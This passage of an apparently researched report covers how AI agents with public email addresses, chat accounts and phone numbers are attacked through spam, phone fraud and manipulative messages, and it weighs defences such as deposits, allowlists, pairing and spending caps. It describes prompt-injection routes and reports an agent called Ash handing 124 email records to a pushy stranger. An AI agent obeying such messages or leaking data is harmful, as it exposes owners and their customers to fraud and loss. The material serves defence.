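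The scheme relies on the sender knowing more about the email than the recipient does before reading it. If sending an email costs *c*, the deposit is *φ*, and the recipient keeps it with probability *p*, the sender's average cost is *c* + *pφ*. Suppose the deposit is ten cents. A haulier who loses it once in 100 emails loses an average of a tenth of a cent per email in deposits, while an advertiser who loses it nine times out of ten loses nine cents. Storm's pharmacy emails earned less than a thousandth of a cent each, so even a tiny deposit would have made them unprofitable.

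In Loder and colleagues' model, deposits sometimes leave recipients better off than a free filter that never makes a mistake. Such a filter blocks every email that isn't worth the recipient's time. With a deposit, a sender who badly wants to reach her can still do so, and she can keep the money as compensation.

The argument is stronger for agents than for people because an agent's owner pays a known price for every message the model reads. If Fiu's owner had collected 15 cents for each hostile email, the money would have covered the cost of the challenge. Deposits would also limit floods of email, since a sender would need the money for every message in advance.

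Deposits are less effective against targeted fraud. An attacker who could steal $1,000 will risk ten cents if he has better than a one in 10,000 chance of success. He may also pay with a stolen card. Raising the deposit to $20 would deter more attackers, but it would also deter a customer who only wants to know when his sofa will arrive.

Someone also has to decide which deposits to keep. If the model decides, a stranger can try to persuade it to return his money, and an owner who keeps every deposit would soon drive away honest correspondents. Email never had a payment system shared by all senders and recipients, and deposits didn't come into general use. They could be easier to introduce on a marketplace or platform for agents, where both sides already have accounts and the operator can settle disputes.

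### The rules for bulk senders

The large mail providers eventually imposed conditions on bulk senders. Since February 2024, anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts has had to authenticate them, avoid sending unwanted mail and make unsubscribing easy, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time and Microsoft followed in May 2025, according to the compliance checklist *Google and Yahoo Bulk Sender Requirements*.

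Google tells senders in its *Email sender guidelines* to keep their spam rate, the proportion of messages that users report as spam, below 0.3%. GMass, which sells software for sending bulk mail through Gmail, advises staying under 0.1% and never reaching 0.3%. Senders above 0.3% can't get Google's help with delivery problems. Google began enforcing the rules more strictly in November 2025 and now rejects some non-compliant mail, either temporarily or permanently.

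These rules make it harder for a large company to ignore complaints, but GMass concluded that they were unlikely to have much effect on people who send unsolicited sales pitches in smaller numbers. Saleshandy, another seller of email software, advises its customers to send 30 to 50 emails a day from each of five to ten addresses, so that complaints about one address do less damage to the rest. Agents can spread their messages this way even more easily than salespeople can. The iLands agents' emails to Jeff Sebo came nowhere near 5,000 a day.

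Complaint rates are also a poor measure of how a sender treats agents. A person who receives a manipulative email may report it, but an agent that falls for one has no reason to, and neither does an agent that ignores it. An attacker who writes only to agents could therefore avoid complaints entirely. Letting agents report spam would help, but four false reports in 1,000 emails would put an honest sender over the limit. Fiu, which came to treat nearly everything as an attack, would have made many false reports.

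### What the law changed

The American CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 lets companies send advertising by email without permission, but they must give honest sender details and subject lines, include a postal address, and stop when the recipient asks. The European Union's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 instead requires consent before a company emails advertising to an individual. The main exception lets a company advertise similar products to its existing customers, provided those customers can opt out.

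Neither law ended spam. Security companies estimated that it made up 65% of email in June 2004, 89% in 2010 and 60% in 2014. One reason is that criminals ignore the rules and often work from other countries. Loder and colleagues quote Timothy Muris, then chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying he would advise people not to waste time on a proposed national do-not-email list, because most spammers were already breaking the law. Loder and colleagues also argue that CAN-SPAM weakened protection in some places by overriding state laws.

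The laws did give honest companies a clear standard, and working unsubscribe links are one result. The laws should have a similar effect on companies whose agents send advertising, since using an agent doesn't exempt the company. An iLands agent's offer of paid research probably counts as commercial email under CAN-SPAM, but the thank-you note to Rob Pike probably doesn't, because it advertised nothing. CAN-SPAM also forbids automatically opening multiple email accounts to send commercial mail that breaks its main rules, which could matter when agents open their own mailboxes. But individuals can't sue under the act, which leaves enforcement mostly to federal and state authorities and internet providers.

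Anti-spam law offers the owner of a contactable agent little protection against manipulation, because an email that tricks the agent into revealing customers' addresses doesn't have to advertise anything. Laws against fraud or computer misuse may apply, but the owner would first have to notice the email and find its sender.

### Who pays for better filtering

Spam is now a manageable nuisance for most people, largely because big providers became good at blocking it. A provider with hundreds of millions of mailboxes sees a new spam campaign early and can spread the cost of its defences over all its users. Reiley and Rao conclude that these economies of scale helped concentrate email among a few companies. Anyone can still set up a mail server, but those companies decide whether its messages reach most people.

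Much of the burden of spam defences falls on small senders. According to the CircleID post, a machine sending email for the first time has a more than 95% chance of sending spam. Providers therefore have good reason to distrust every new server, including one a haulier has just set up. Google also put new bulk-sending domains on a faster enforcement timetable than established ones. Pagani and colleagues found that Postgrey, a common greylisting program, exempted all ten large webmail providers they tested, so mail from those providers avoided a delay that a small company's mail would face.

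People who run their own mail servers have long complained that large providers reject their messages or send them to spam without a useful explanation. An agent with its own domain will probably have the same trouble. Using an established mail service would avoid some of this, but if the agent shares a domain with thousands of others, their behaviour also affects its reputation. If a few of them send too many sales pitches, the freight company's delivery confirmations could stop reaching its hauliers.

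## What telephone fraud taught about open addresses

Software can examine an email before anyone reads it, but a phone call has no content to examine until someone answers and the caller speaks. Calls can also cost the recipient money. A company with a toll-free number pays for every call it receives, and anyone who returns a call to an expensive foreign number pays for the return call. Several frauds exploit these charges without the fraudster having to speak.

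An agent's model has to start running before the purpose of a call is known, although the interruption doesn't bother the agent as it would a person. The owner usually pays for the line and the model by the minute, so a silent call can cost as much as a conversation.

### Current volumes of calls and losses

Americans received about 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, or 13 per person, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). The count comes from the call-blocking company YouMail and includes legal calls, such as pharmacy reminders. The June total was 4.25 billion, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026).

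Consumers reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud of all kinds in 2025, up from just over $12 billion the year before, according to the Federal Trade Commission's testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). Most victims never report their losses, and the agency estimates that the true total for 2024 could be as high as $195.9 billion. Frauds that began with a phone call accounted for $1.1 billion of the losses reported in 2025, compared with $639 million for texts and $569 million for email, according to Security Boulevard's *U.S. Consumers Lost $2.1 Billion in Social Media Scams in 2025* (2026).

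Phone calls started 11% of the frauds in which people reported losing money, and emails 10%, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026). The average loss by phone was 1.5 to 2 times the average loss by email. A live conversation may be more persuasive, but the victims also differ. Phone calls were the most costly form of contact for people aged 80 and over, some of whom have large savings.

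### One-ring calls

The one-ring fraud is also called wangiri, Japanese for "one ring and drop". The fraudster obtains phone numbers that are expensive to call, often abroad, and arranges to receive part of the charge. His software then calls thousands of people and hangs up after a ring or two. Some call back out of curiosity, and the charge appears on their phone bill. Most of the money goes to the fraudster, according to the FTC (2019). CBS News' *Federal Communications Commission Warns Against Robocall Scheme* adds that he may ring several times to encourage a callback.

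A person who falls for this will probably do so once, but an agent instructed to return every missed call could do it all night. A recording of hold music would be enough to keep the agent on the line. If a fraudster rang it 500 times from different numbers, and each callback lasted two minutes at $3 a minute, the owner would owe $3,000 by morning.

The FCC advises people not to call back numbers they don't recognise. Those who never make international calls can ask their phone company to block them, according to a copy of the advice published by NJBIA, a New Jersey business association. This would suit a freight company that works in one country. But several Caribbean countries share the +1 code with the United States and Canada, so their numbers look domestic, and the company's software should check the area code as well as the country code.

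A voicemail makes the fraud more convincing. If a caller leaves a message saying that load 4471 is stuck at customs and gives a number to ring, the agent has a sensible reason to call. The agent should look up the haulier's number in the company's records and call that number instead.

### Premium numbers and verification codes

Fraudsters can also make money from the texts a company sends. Many websites text a verification code to anyone who enters a phone number. A fraudster makes a deal with a phone company that controls a block of numbers and receives a fee for each text delivered to them. His software enters those numbers into a website's form, the website sends thousands of codes that nobody reads, and he and the phone company share the fees. In February 2023, Elon Musk estimated that this fraud was costing Twitter $60 million a year, though he didn't publish the calculation. Twitter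 then restricted login codes by text to paying subscribers.

If a stranger can choose where an agent sends texts, they can run up its owner's bill. If the freight company's agent texts delivery updates to any number a caller gives, 10,000 requests would cost the company $1,500 at 15 cents per text. Pairing over a phone line has the same weakness, because the agent replies to each unknown sender with a code. The owner can avoid most of these charges by limiting how many texts the agent sends to unknown numbers and blocking texts to places where the company does no business.

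Toll-free numbers are vulnerable to a similar scheme in reverse. The company that owns the number pays for incoming calls, and part of the money goes to the phone company where each call began. A dishonest phone company can profit by having software call toll-free numbers and stay on the line. An AI agent answering these calls might keep asking whether anyone is there, when a human receptionist would hang up after a few seconds of silence.

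### Floods of calls

A flood of calls can make a phone number useless even if every call is free. In October 2016, a teenager in Arizona posted a link that made iPhones call the emergency number 911 repeatedly. Police in the town of Surprise received more than 100 hang-up calls within minutes.

The average number of calls in progress equals the rate at which calls arrive multiplied by their average length. If the freight company's system can handle 20 calls at once and each fake call lasts three minutes, about seven calls a minute will fill it. If the agent hangs up after 20 seconds on anyone who hasn't given a load number, the attacker needs 60 calls a minute to fill it. A short limit for unknown callers is therefore an effective defence, although some drivers may need longer than 20 seconds to find their paperwork.

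Renting more lines can be too expensive. A cloud service could let the agent answer 1,000 calls at once, so that honest hauliers could still get through. But if each call cost 10 cents a minute, the flood would cost $6,000 an hour.

Criminals sometimes flood a victim's phone with calls so that the bank can't reach him about a suspicious transfer. The same method could stop an agent from reaching its owner to confirm a payment. The agent should therefore treat an unanswered call as a refusal, however urgent the request seems.

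### The password reset that cost Clorox millions

In the costliest phone attacks, the caller reaches someone who can grant access to accounts. Clorox, an American maker of household products, had hired the technology company Cognizant to run its help desk. In August 2023, an attacker phoned the desk, pretended to be an employee and said he didn't have a password. Clorox alleged in a July 2025 lawsuit that the staff gave him one without checking who he was. It said they also reset the employee's multi-factor authentication, the second check meant to stop someone who has only a password.

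The attacker used this access to get into Clorox's network, and the company had to take systems offline and process orders by hand. Its sales fell by 20% in the quarter of the attack. Clorox puts its losses at about $380 million, including $49 million for repairing the damage. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, not to manage its cybersecurity. A court would have to decide how much of the loss Cognizant should bear.

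Help desks are hard to protect because many honest callers can't pass the usual checks. Someone who has lost her phone and forgotten her password can't log in to prove who she is. Turning away everyone in this position would make the desk secure, but it would also leave those honest callers without help.

An agent could do better than Cognizant's staff allegedly did if the program around it refused to reset an account until a manager approved the request in the company's own app, regardless of how upset the caller sounded. But an agent that can reset accounts on its own judgement may do worse than a person. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, an agent called Ash handed over 124 email records after a stranger complained and claimed to be short of time.

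Fraudsters also pretend to work for a help desk. Technical and customer support fraud cost Americans $2.1 billion in 2025, according to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. A caller could similarly tell an agent that he works for its software supplier and needs the agent's keys to fix a fault.

### Texts to the wrong number

Some frauds begin with a text that seems to have been sent by mistake. *Scammers know your name, and they're counting on you to reply* (Arntz, 2026) describes another opening, a text containing only the recipient's name and a question mark. The natural answer is "Who's this?", and the sender may then spend weeks on friendly conversation before mentioning an investment. Even if the recipient stops after the first reply, it shows that someone at the number is willing to engage, so the scammer can use the number again or sell it.

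An agent that always answers confirms to everyone who writes that its address works. This matters little for a company's published number. The greater risk is that strangers learn a language model is answering. In experiments by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, emails written to fool one model often fooled others without any changes, so a list of phone numbers answered by agents could be more valuable to a fraudster than a list of numbers answered by people.

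Some hauliers begin with "Hello?" and wait, so an agent that ignored vague texts would ignore them too. As a compromise, the owner could have ordinary software send one fixed reply, such as "Delivery line. Please send your load number", and start the model only if the next text contains a valid number. The fixed reply still reveals that the line is active, but it gives the sender no conversation to build on.

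### What do-not-call lists can do

The United States has had a national do-not-call registry since 2003. Telemarketers must remove the numbers on it from their own lists at least every 31 days. The registry contained 258.5 million numbers in September 2025, according to the FTC's *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025). Consumers filed 2.6 million complaints about unwanted calls in the preceding year, about a quarter more than the year before but well below the 5 million of 2021.

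The list probably explains only a little of the decline. Of the 2.6 million complaints, 1.6 million were about robocalls, and most sales robocalls are illegal whether or not the number is on the list. The FTC attributes the fall in robocall complaints since their 2017 peak to its action against internet phone companies and dialling services, according to Orrick's *FTC reports to Congress on National Do Not Call Registry* (2026).

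Complaints are also an unreliable measure of how many calls people get, since some people may have stopped complaining. Americans received more than 50 billion robocalls in 2025, according to PBS, and in December of that year the consumer group US PIRG reported that robocalls had reached a six-year high.

The list protects consumers much better than companies, so it offers little to the freight company. An owner whose personal agent has its own number could register it and expect fewer calls from honest telemarketers, but not from fraudsters, who don't consult the list.

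### The 2024 ruling on AI voices

In February 2024, the FCC ruled that voices generated by AI count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. A caller therefore needs the recipient's consent before using one, except in emergencies and a few other cases. For telemarketing, the consent must be in writing. The ruling doesn't ban AI voices, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024) pointed out in response to reports that it did.

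The ruling also applies to honest agents. The FCC wrote that the act makes no exception for technology described as equivalent to a live agent, according to Kelley Drye's *FCC Declares TCPA Restrictions Apply to AI-Generated Calls*. A haulier who leaves his number with a freight company's agent and asks for a call about his delivery has probably consented to that call. But if a prankster leaves someone else's number, the agent may call a person who never consented. The act lets people sue for $500 per illegal call, so careless callbacks can be expensive even at ordinary phone rates.

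In August 2024, the FCC (2024) proposed further rules for AI calls, including a requirement to disclose that a call uses AI. It also asked for information about tools that could warn people of such calls. According to the Congressional Research Service, a bill that would require disclosure was still before Congress in May 2026, and Congress had held no hearings specifically on robocalls in that session.

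Lingo Telecom, which carried the fake Biden calls, agreed in August 2024 to pay $1 million, or about $250 per call, in a settlement over the rules on verifying callers' numbers, not the ruling on AI voices. Many other fines go unpaid. In 2023, the government collected none of the penalties the FCC imposed that year for illegal robocalls. The FCC can't sue to collect fines itself, and the Department of Justice pursued only two of the nine cases the FCC referred to it between 2018 and late 2023.

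The ruling gives legitimate companies a clear rule and victims a legal claim, but it is unlikely to deter a fraudster abroad who is already breaking several other laws.

### Tracing a call back to its source

A false caller ID doesn't hide which phone company passed on a call. When the Industry Traceback Group investigates a suspicious call, it starts with the company that delivered it and asks who passed the call to them. The group then asks that company the same question, and continues until it reaches the company where the call began or one that can't answer. Phone companies must respond within 24 hours, so a call that passed through six of them could take up to six days to trace.

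The company at the end of the chain must investigate its customer and stop any illegal calls. The FCC can remove uncooperative companies from its Robocall Mitigation Database, and other phone companies must then refuse their calls. In August 2025, the FCC removed 185 companies that had appeared in tracebacks, then more than 1,200 others later that month.

Americans were still receiving over 4 billion robocalls a month in 2026, but this doesn't prove that the removals failed, because the total includes legal calls and might have been higher without them. The Congressional Research Service notes that call volumes often fall after a major enforcement action and then recover as callers find new numbers. Regulators are now trying to stop more calls before they start. In *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, Carr (2026) complained that some phone companies don't do enough to vet their customers.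 *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the FCC voted in November to stop several Chinese telecom companies from getting direct access to American phone numbers.

Tracing a fraudulent call comes too late to protect an agent's owner from that fraud, but it may help prevent another. The agent's software should record each call's time, displayed number and length, since investigators need these details. Email has no comparable industry-wide system for tracing a message back through each company that handled it.

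### Screening unknown callers

Before a phone rings, an automated voice can also ask an unknown caller for a name and reason, and the owner reads the answer before deciding whether to pick up. Google's Pixel phones have offered this since 2018, and Apple added it to iPhones in 2025. It partly removes the telephone's main disadvantage compared with email, which is that people have to answer a call to find out what it is about.

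Wireless companies flag or block 45 billion scam calls a year, according to figures from their trade association that PBS reported. People still received 50 billion robocalls in 2025, though the two totals could overlap because a flagged call may still ring. Neither total measures how many genuine calls the companies blocked by mistake, which makes it hard to judge how well the filters work. In its *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Robocall Scorecard* (2026), the FCC proposed rating phone companies on their results and asked how it should measure wrongly blocked calls.

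An agent with a phone number can screen callers at very little cost. A recording could ask for a name and load number, and software with simple speech recognition could check the number against the company's records before the main model starts. This would stop most silent and automated calls, but not a fraudster who knows a real load number.

The freight company's agent will also face screening when it calls other people. It should immediately give the company's name and the load number, and hang up if it gets no useful answer. Otherwise, two automated systems could keep questioning each other at the owner's expense.

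### Bots that waste fraudsters' time

Some companies have used AI agents to waste fraudsters' time. In November 2024, the British phone company O2 introduced Daisy, an AI system with the voice of an elderly woman who chats about her family and her lemon meringue pie. O2 got Daisy's phone number onto lists that scammers use. The company said Daisy could keep scammers talking for up to 40 minutes, according to OPB's *A phone company developed an AI 'granny' to beat scammers* (2024).

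O2 later claimed that Daisy had wasted hundreds of hours of scammers' time, ISPreview reported. Five hundred hours would be about three months of full-time work for one scammer, which is little given how many people work in scam call centres. O2 measured how long scammers spent on the phone, not whether they defrauded fewer people. Willison (2025), in *O2 unveils Daisy, the AI granny wasting scammers’ time*, couldn't tell whether Daisy was a lasting project or a marketing gimmick.

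Using bots to waste fraudsters' time is still sound in principle, because a fraudster has limited working hours and a company can run many copies of a bot. But the advantage disappears when the fraudster also uses an AI system, because the call then wastes no person's time and both sides pay for it.

The same trick also works against agents. Lenny, a much older bot, only plays recordings of a rambling old man, yet it has kept telemarketers talking for more than ten minutes at a time. Someone could play similar recordings to the freight company's agent. An ordinary agent shouldn't try to waste a fraudster's time in return, since its owner would pay for the conversation and an honest haulier might be waiting.

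### When an agent should call back or pay

An agent shouldn't spend money just because a caller asks it to. If someone asks for a callback, the agent should use a number that the owner already has on file. The FTC (2026) similarly advises people who get texts demanding unpaid road tolls to contact the toll agency through a phone number or website they know is real. Calling a number in the suspicious message won't verify it, because the fraudster will answer.

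Calling the number on file to confirm a payment works only if a stranger cannot get that number changed. If a caller first persuades the agent to update a haulier's phone number and then asks it to pay a new bank account, the confirmation call will go to the caller. The company could require a person to approve new phone numbers, and wait a few days before using one to confirm a payment. A thief who has taken over the haulier's phone line could still answer, so large payments need a second check, such as approval from someone who knows the haulier.

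New customers have no number on file. The agent can find a company's number on its official website, but a driver who works alone may not have a website. The agent can still answer his questions during the call and leave any payment or expensive callback to a person.

A spending cap limits what a fraudster can earn even when the agent doesn't recognise the fraud. If the agent may spend at most *c* on calls and texts to an unknown contact, a fraudster who receives a share *s* of the charges can earn at most *s* × *c* from that contact. With a cap of five cents and a half share, he would earn at most 2.5 cents, which may not cover the cost of finding the agent and calling it. Without a cap, a single two-minute callback at $3 a minute would earn him $3 at the same share.

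Because a fraudster can display a different number for every call, unknown callers, like unknown email senders, need a shared daily spending limit, with a lower limit for expensive destinations. These limits will occasionally cut off an honest caller, such as a driver who has broken down abroad, so the agent should be able to transfer urgent calls to a person before the money runs out.

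## Deciding which messages reach the agent

One kind of admission policy is a recording that asks callers for a load number before the main model starts. Owners can filter messages to an agent's email address or chat account in a similar way. Because the filter runs before the model reads anything, a rejected message can't manipulate the agent and costs the owner almost nothing. But the filter can use only simple facts, such as who sent the message, how long it is and how many others arrived that day, so it can't determine whether an unknown sender has a good reason to write.

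### OpenClaw's four settings

OpenClaw has four settings for direct messages: pairing, allowlist, open and disabled. Pairing is the default on most chat channels, according to OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists*.

Suppose a new haulier writes to the freight company's agent on WhatsApp. Under pairing, OpenClaw sends him an eight-character code instead of processing his message. The code expires after an hour, and he doesn't get another if he writes again before then. According to OpenClaw's *Pairing*, each channel account can have only three pending requests, and OpenClaw ignores other newcomers until a place becomes free. The owner sees the sender's ID and some details, then approves or dismisses the request.

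These limits keep a stranger from flooding the owner with requests or running up a large bill for codes sent by text. If the owner leaves the queue alone, OpenClaw sends at most 72 codes a day from one account, which would cost about $11 at 15 cents each. But three hostile accounts that ask again every hour can keep the queue full, so genuine newcomers would rarely get a code, though people the owner has already approved could still write. Blocking newcomers was even easier in versions from 2026.2.26 until the fix in 2026.3.31, because all accounts on a channel shared one limit. Requests to one account could block newcomers on another, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-41346* (2026).

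Pairing works best if the owner hears the code from the person who received it. If the haulier reads it out over the phone, the owner knows which request came from the haulier. An owner who clicks "Approve" beside a familiar name may be trusting a name that the sender chose. The impostor in the field study who copied Chris's display name could have sent a pairing request under that name.

In OpenClaw, a "command owner" can change the agent's configuration and approve the commands it runs. If an installation has no command owner, approving someone from the command line automatically gives that person the role. Someone who tests a new agent by approving a friend this way could therefore give the friend control of it. In OpenClaw's graphical control panel, the owner has to select the role separately.

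The allowlist setting blocks unknown senders without offering them a code, so there is no queue for an attacker to fill. The owner must add each person manually, which is practical for an agent with a few regular correspondents. An allowlist doesn't help if a criminal takes over an approved account, because the messages still come from an approved ID. Strangers' text can also reach the model when an approved person writes, because OpenClaw by default includes quoted text and earlier messages from the thread, even if someone outside the allowlist wrote them. The owner can restrict this to text from approved senders.

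The open setting admits everyone, but only if the owner also puts an asterisk in the allowlist. This makes it hard to open an agent by accident. If the list contains only named people, OpenClaw still admits only those people.

Under the open setting, the asterisk also lets anyone on that channel use slash commands (typed instructions that control the agent), unless the owner has set a separate list for commands or a particular command is reserved for command owners. By default, all direct messages go into one session, so a stranger joins the owner's existing conversation with the agent. The stranger could ask what the owner wanted that morning, and the answer would be in the model's context. OpenClaw tells owners to give each sender a separate session if more than one person can message the agent.

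Under the disabled setting, the agent ignores all direct messages. This suits an agent used only through the control panel or in group chats, which have their own settings. Strangers can still reach the model through the web pages, documents and emails it reads. OpenClaw's *Security and access control* warns that prompt injection is possible even when the owner is the only person who can message the agent.

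The defaults also vary by channel. A few workplace chat services, such as ClickClack, admit every member of the workspace, according to OpenClaw's *Security*. This is less reasonable in a workspace that includes contractors and former clients than in an office of six people. OpenClaw lists 20 channels that support pairing, including Discord, WhatsApp and text messages, but not email. An owner who gives the agent an email address therefore needs another way to filter senders, most obviously through the mail provider.

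### When owners approve too many people

Any system that asks the owner about each newcomer depends on the owner paying attention. HEY, an email service for people, asks its users to approve or reject every first-time sender. A screenshot in HEY's *The Screener* shows 165 senders waiting. At five seconds each, reviewing them would take about 14 minutes, and a user in a hurry may well approve every name that looks plausible.

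A spam filter leaves fewer messages to screen but can't replace the screening. HEY's *Screen emails like you screen calls* explains that its spam filter runs first, and that the remaining senders include salespeople and newsletters that someone else signed the user up for. For an agent, the remaining mail would also include the careful, polite emails that are most likely to manipulate it.

OpenClaw's limit of three requests prevents a backlog of 165, but a sender whom the owner dismisses can ask again later. Similar persistence got an attacker into Uber's systems in 2022. The attacker had a contractor's password and triggered repeated login requests until the contractor approved one. Making each dismissal last a month would be safer, and a haulier dismissed by mistake could phone the owner.

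An agent's owner could have a contact-request folder that shows only each newcomer's address and subject line. Strangers then have one line to make their case, and the owner can review requests quickly without reading long stories or abuse. But a subject line such as "Load 4471 delayed" looks the same whether a haulier or a fraudster wrote it, so the owner should compare the address with the booking. The owner should also read the folder personally, because if the agent sorts it, the subject lines reach the model, and one of them might contain an instruction.

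### Allowlists for email

AgentMail's customers can allow or block individual addresses and whole domains, with separate lists for new incoming mail, replies and outgoing mail. By default, anyone can send mail to an agent's address. Once the owner adds an entry to an allowlist, AgentMail blocks everyone else, according to its help page *How do I set up allowlists and blocklists?* Nylas, which also provides mailboxes for agents, likewise delivers every incoming message unless the owner sets rules.

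AgentMail keeps blocked mail but doesn't send the alert that normally activates the agent. Reading blocked mail requires an access key with a special permission. An owner could use this to build a contact-request folder by keeping that permission and giving the agent a key without it. If the agent also had the permission, it could read the messages that the block was supposed to keep from it.

A stranger can get past an email allowlist by forging the "From" line, a problem that lists of chat IDs mostly avoid. The security company Sophos warns that a forged email can bypass Sophos's scans if the administrator allows the address without requiring authentication. Spammers often forge the recipient's own domain because they know many people allow it, according to Williams College's *Why OIT does not allowlist domains?*. An email allowlist should therefore admit a message only if the address is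 on the list and the message passes DMARC.

Approving a sender can also switch off other protections. According to Ada's *Trusted senders*, mail from trusted senders skips the company's check for automatic messages. This is useful if the agent must process automatic notices from a supplier's system. But if that system also acknowledges every email it receives, trusting it removes one of the defences against a reply loop.

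Allowlists become less accurate as people change jobs and companies change suppliers. Vida's *Email*, a guide from another company that provides addresses for agents, advises owners to review their lists periodically and remove entries they no longer need. An old entry for a haulier is particularly risky if he has gone out of business and let his domain lapse. Someone else can then register the domain, set up DMARC correctly and pass every check.

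### Replies to the agent's own emails

A strict allowlist can block replies that an agent needs when it contacts new people. If the agent asks a restaurant for a table, the answer comes from an address that isn't on the list. AgentMail avoids this by checking replies against separate lists, which admit everyone by default, instead of the list for new mail. It treats an email as a reply if the In-Reply-To field identifies a message that the agent sent.

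For agents that make bookings, AgentMail recommends accepting new messages only from the owner's organisation, but letting anyone the agent has written to reply. The agent then chooses which strangers can write to it, which is much safer than accepting messages from any stranger.

A hostile message can still get in. The restaurant itself may write one. Someone there may also forward the agent's email to another person, who might then be able to reply to it, since the field identifies a message and not a sender. And a stranger could persuade an approved contact to have the agent email him, after which his answer would count as a reply. An owner can block the person who received the forwarded email by accepting replies only from the address the agent wrote to, though this would also block some honest answers from a colleague or a different mailbox. This rule wouldn't stop the restaurant or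 the stranger, because the agent wrote to both of them. The owner can make the stranger's trick harder by requiring his own approval before the agent emails anyone new at a contact's request.

### Separate and temporary addresses

The owner can also give each correspondent a different address. With a service such as AgentMail, the freight company could give each of 50 hauliers an address that accepts mail only from that haulier's domain. If anyone else writes to one of these addresses, the company knows which haulier's address leaked and can replace it without affecting the other 49.

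However, an individual mailbox's lists can override a company-wide block. AgentMail checks the mailbox's lists first and ignores the company-wide lists if it finds a match, according to AgentMail's *Lists*. Suppose a thief takes over a haulier's mail system and the company adds the haulier's domain to its company-wide block list. The company's mailbox for that haulier would still accept the thief's emails, because its own list allows them, until someone removed that entry too.

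Addresses can also expire. The company could create one for load 4471 and close it a week after delivery, so a stranger who later found it in an old email could not reach the agent. But a warehouse that noticed damaged goods after ten days could not reach the agent either, so mail to an expired address should go to a folder that a person checks.

### Forms and limits

A web form with fixed fields limits what a stranger can tell the agent. To reschedule a delivery, the haulier would enter a load number and choose a date from a calendar, with nowhere to claim that the depot manager agreed to something over lunch. Ordinary software can check both fields, so the company may not need a language model for a simple change of date.

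Load numbers make poor passwords, since anyone who knows 4471 can try 4472. The company should add a random code to each booking and require both the load number and the code. Fixed fields also can't describe every problem, such as a refrigerated lorry that has broken down with a load of fish. A comment box would help, but it would bring back the free text that the form was meant to avoid. The company could have a person read the comments and pass only the fixed fields to the agent.

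Limiting how many messages the agent reads reduces the harm from whatever gets past the other rules. If the agent reads at most 50 messages a day from unknown senders and each hostile message has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, an attack will succeed at most once every 200 days on average. But a flood of hostile messages can crowd out honest people. If 20 genuine messages arrive among 980 hostile ones and the agent reads 50 at random, it will see only one genuine message on average. A limit per sender doesn't solve this when the attacker has hundreds of accounts, so people with a valid booking code should have a separate allowance. Requiring everyone else to solve a puzzle or pay a refundable deposit would add some protection, with the same weaknesses as for email.

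### What OpenAI and Meta offer

OpenAI's dots accept texts only from their owners, but their planned email addresses will need a looser rule. Keverenge gives the example of a dot that finds a meeting time for everyone on an email thread. It has to read answers from people the owner hasn't individually approved. A sensible policy would admit replies in threads where the owner has included the dot, and hold new threads from anyone else.

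By contrast, OpenAI's telephone support agent accepts calls from anyone, including people without a ChatGPT account. OpenAI says the agent answers general questions but can't submit a request, start an account review or connect the caller to a person. Even a caller who fooled it completely would gain little, and couldn't get a password reset like the one Clorox's attacker obtained. But an honest caller with a complicated problem has to use another channel.

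Matt Robb set a Facebook Marketplace permission to "Allow Always", which let Meta's Muse reply to buyers without asking him but didn't limit which buyers could write. A seller who wanted Muse to deal only with buyers with good ratings, for example, would need a different kind of control.

### When it pays to admit strangers

An owner can compare what strangers' messages are likely to bring in with what they are likely to cost. Let *s* be the share of unknown messages that are genuine, *V* the value of a genuine message to the owner and *c* the cost of reading any message. Let *q* be the chance that a hostile message succeeds, and *L* the loss if it does. The expected net value of admitting *N* unknown messages is

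*N* × [*sV* − *c* − (1 − *s*)*qL*]

The formula counts every message that isn't genuine as hostile. This overstates the danger if most of those messages are ordinary junk, unless *q* is an average that includes the junk.

In an invented example, an agent receives 1,000 messages from unknown senders. Of these, 20 are genuine and worth $5 each, and the other 980 are hostile, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. The genuine messages bring in $100, and reading all 1,000 costs $50, or five cents each. If the agent can pay invoices and a successful attack costs $10,000, the expected loss from attacks is $980, so admitting every message loses the owner about $930. If the agent can only look up and change delivery dates and a successful attack costs $100, the expected loss is just under $10, and the owner gains about $40. The owner breaks even when a successful attack costs about $510, so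 with these figures, whether it is profitable to admit everyone depends on what the agent can do.

The share of genuine messages can matter as much. If the company prints the address only on delivery notes, perhaps half of the unknown messages will be genuine. Admitting 1,000 of them would then be worth about $1,950, even with a possible loss of $10,000. If only 1% are genuine, they bring in just enough to cover the cost of reading, so with any risk of attack the company should expect to lose money by admitting unknown messages.

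The owner can also admit only some messages. The table uses the original figures and adds two gates. The first is a filter that admits 90% of genuine messages and 10% of hostile ones, and costs nothing to run. The second is a contact-request folder, which the owner reviews without error at five seconds per message. His time is worth $30 an hour.

| Policy for 1,000 unknown messages | Net value if an attack costs $100 | Net value if an attack costs $10,000 |
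|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | +$40 | −$930 |
| Use the filter | +$83 | −$14 |
| Review every request | +$57 | +$57 |
| Admit nobody | $0 | $0 |

For the less powerful agent, the filter beats the owner's review because his time costs about $42, nearly as much as having the model read everything. For the more powerful agent, the review is worth his time only if he does it carefully. If he also approved 5% of the hostile messages, the gain would fall from $57 to about $6. If he approved everyone without looking, he would lose about $930, not counting the value of his time.

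A large but unlikely loss can be hard to see in an average. With 980 hostile messages, there is about a 9% chance that at least one succeeds. An owner with the more powerful agent would therefore usually come out $50 ahead and occasionally lose $10,000 or more. An owner who couldn't afford that loss should be more cautious than the formula implies.

The chance of a successful attack is also hard to estimate. Fiu's record of 6,000 emails without a leak is compatible with a success rate as high as 1 in 2,000, which would reduce the $40 gain to $1. The quantities are not independent, either. Criminals who learn that an agent can make payments will write to it more often and put more work into each message, which lowers *s* and raises *q*. An owner who gives an agent new powers should therefore redo the whole calculation, not just increase *L*.

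### The dispute over closed defaults

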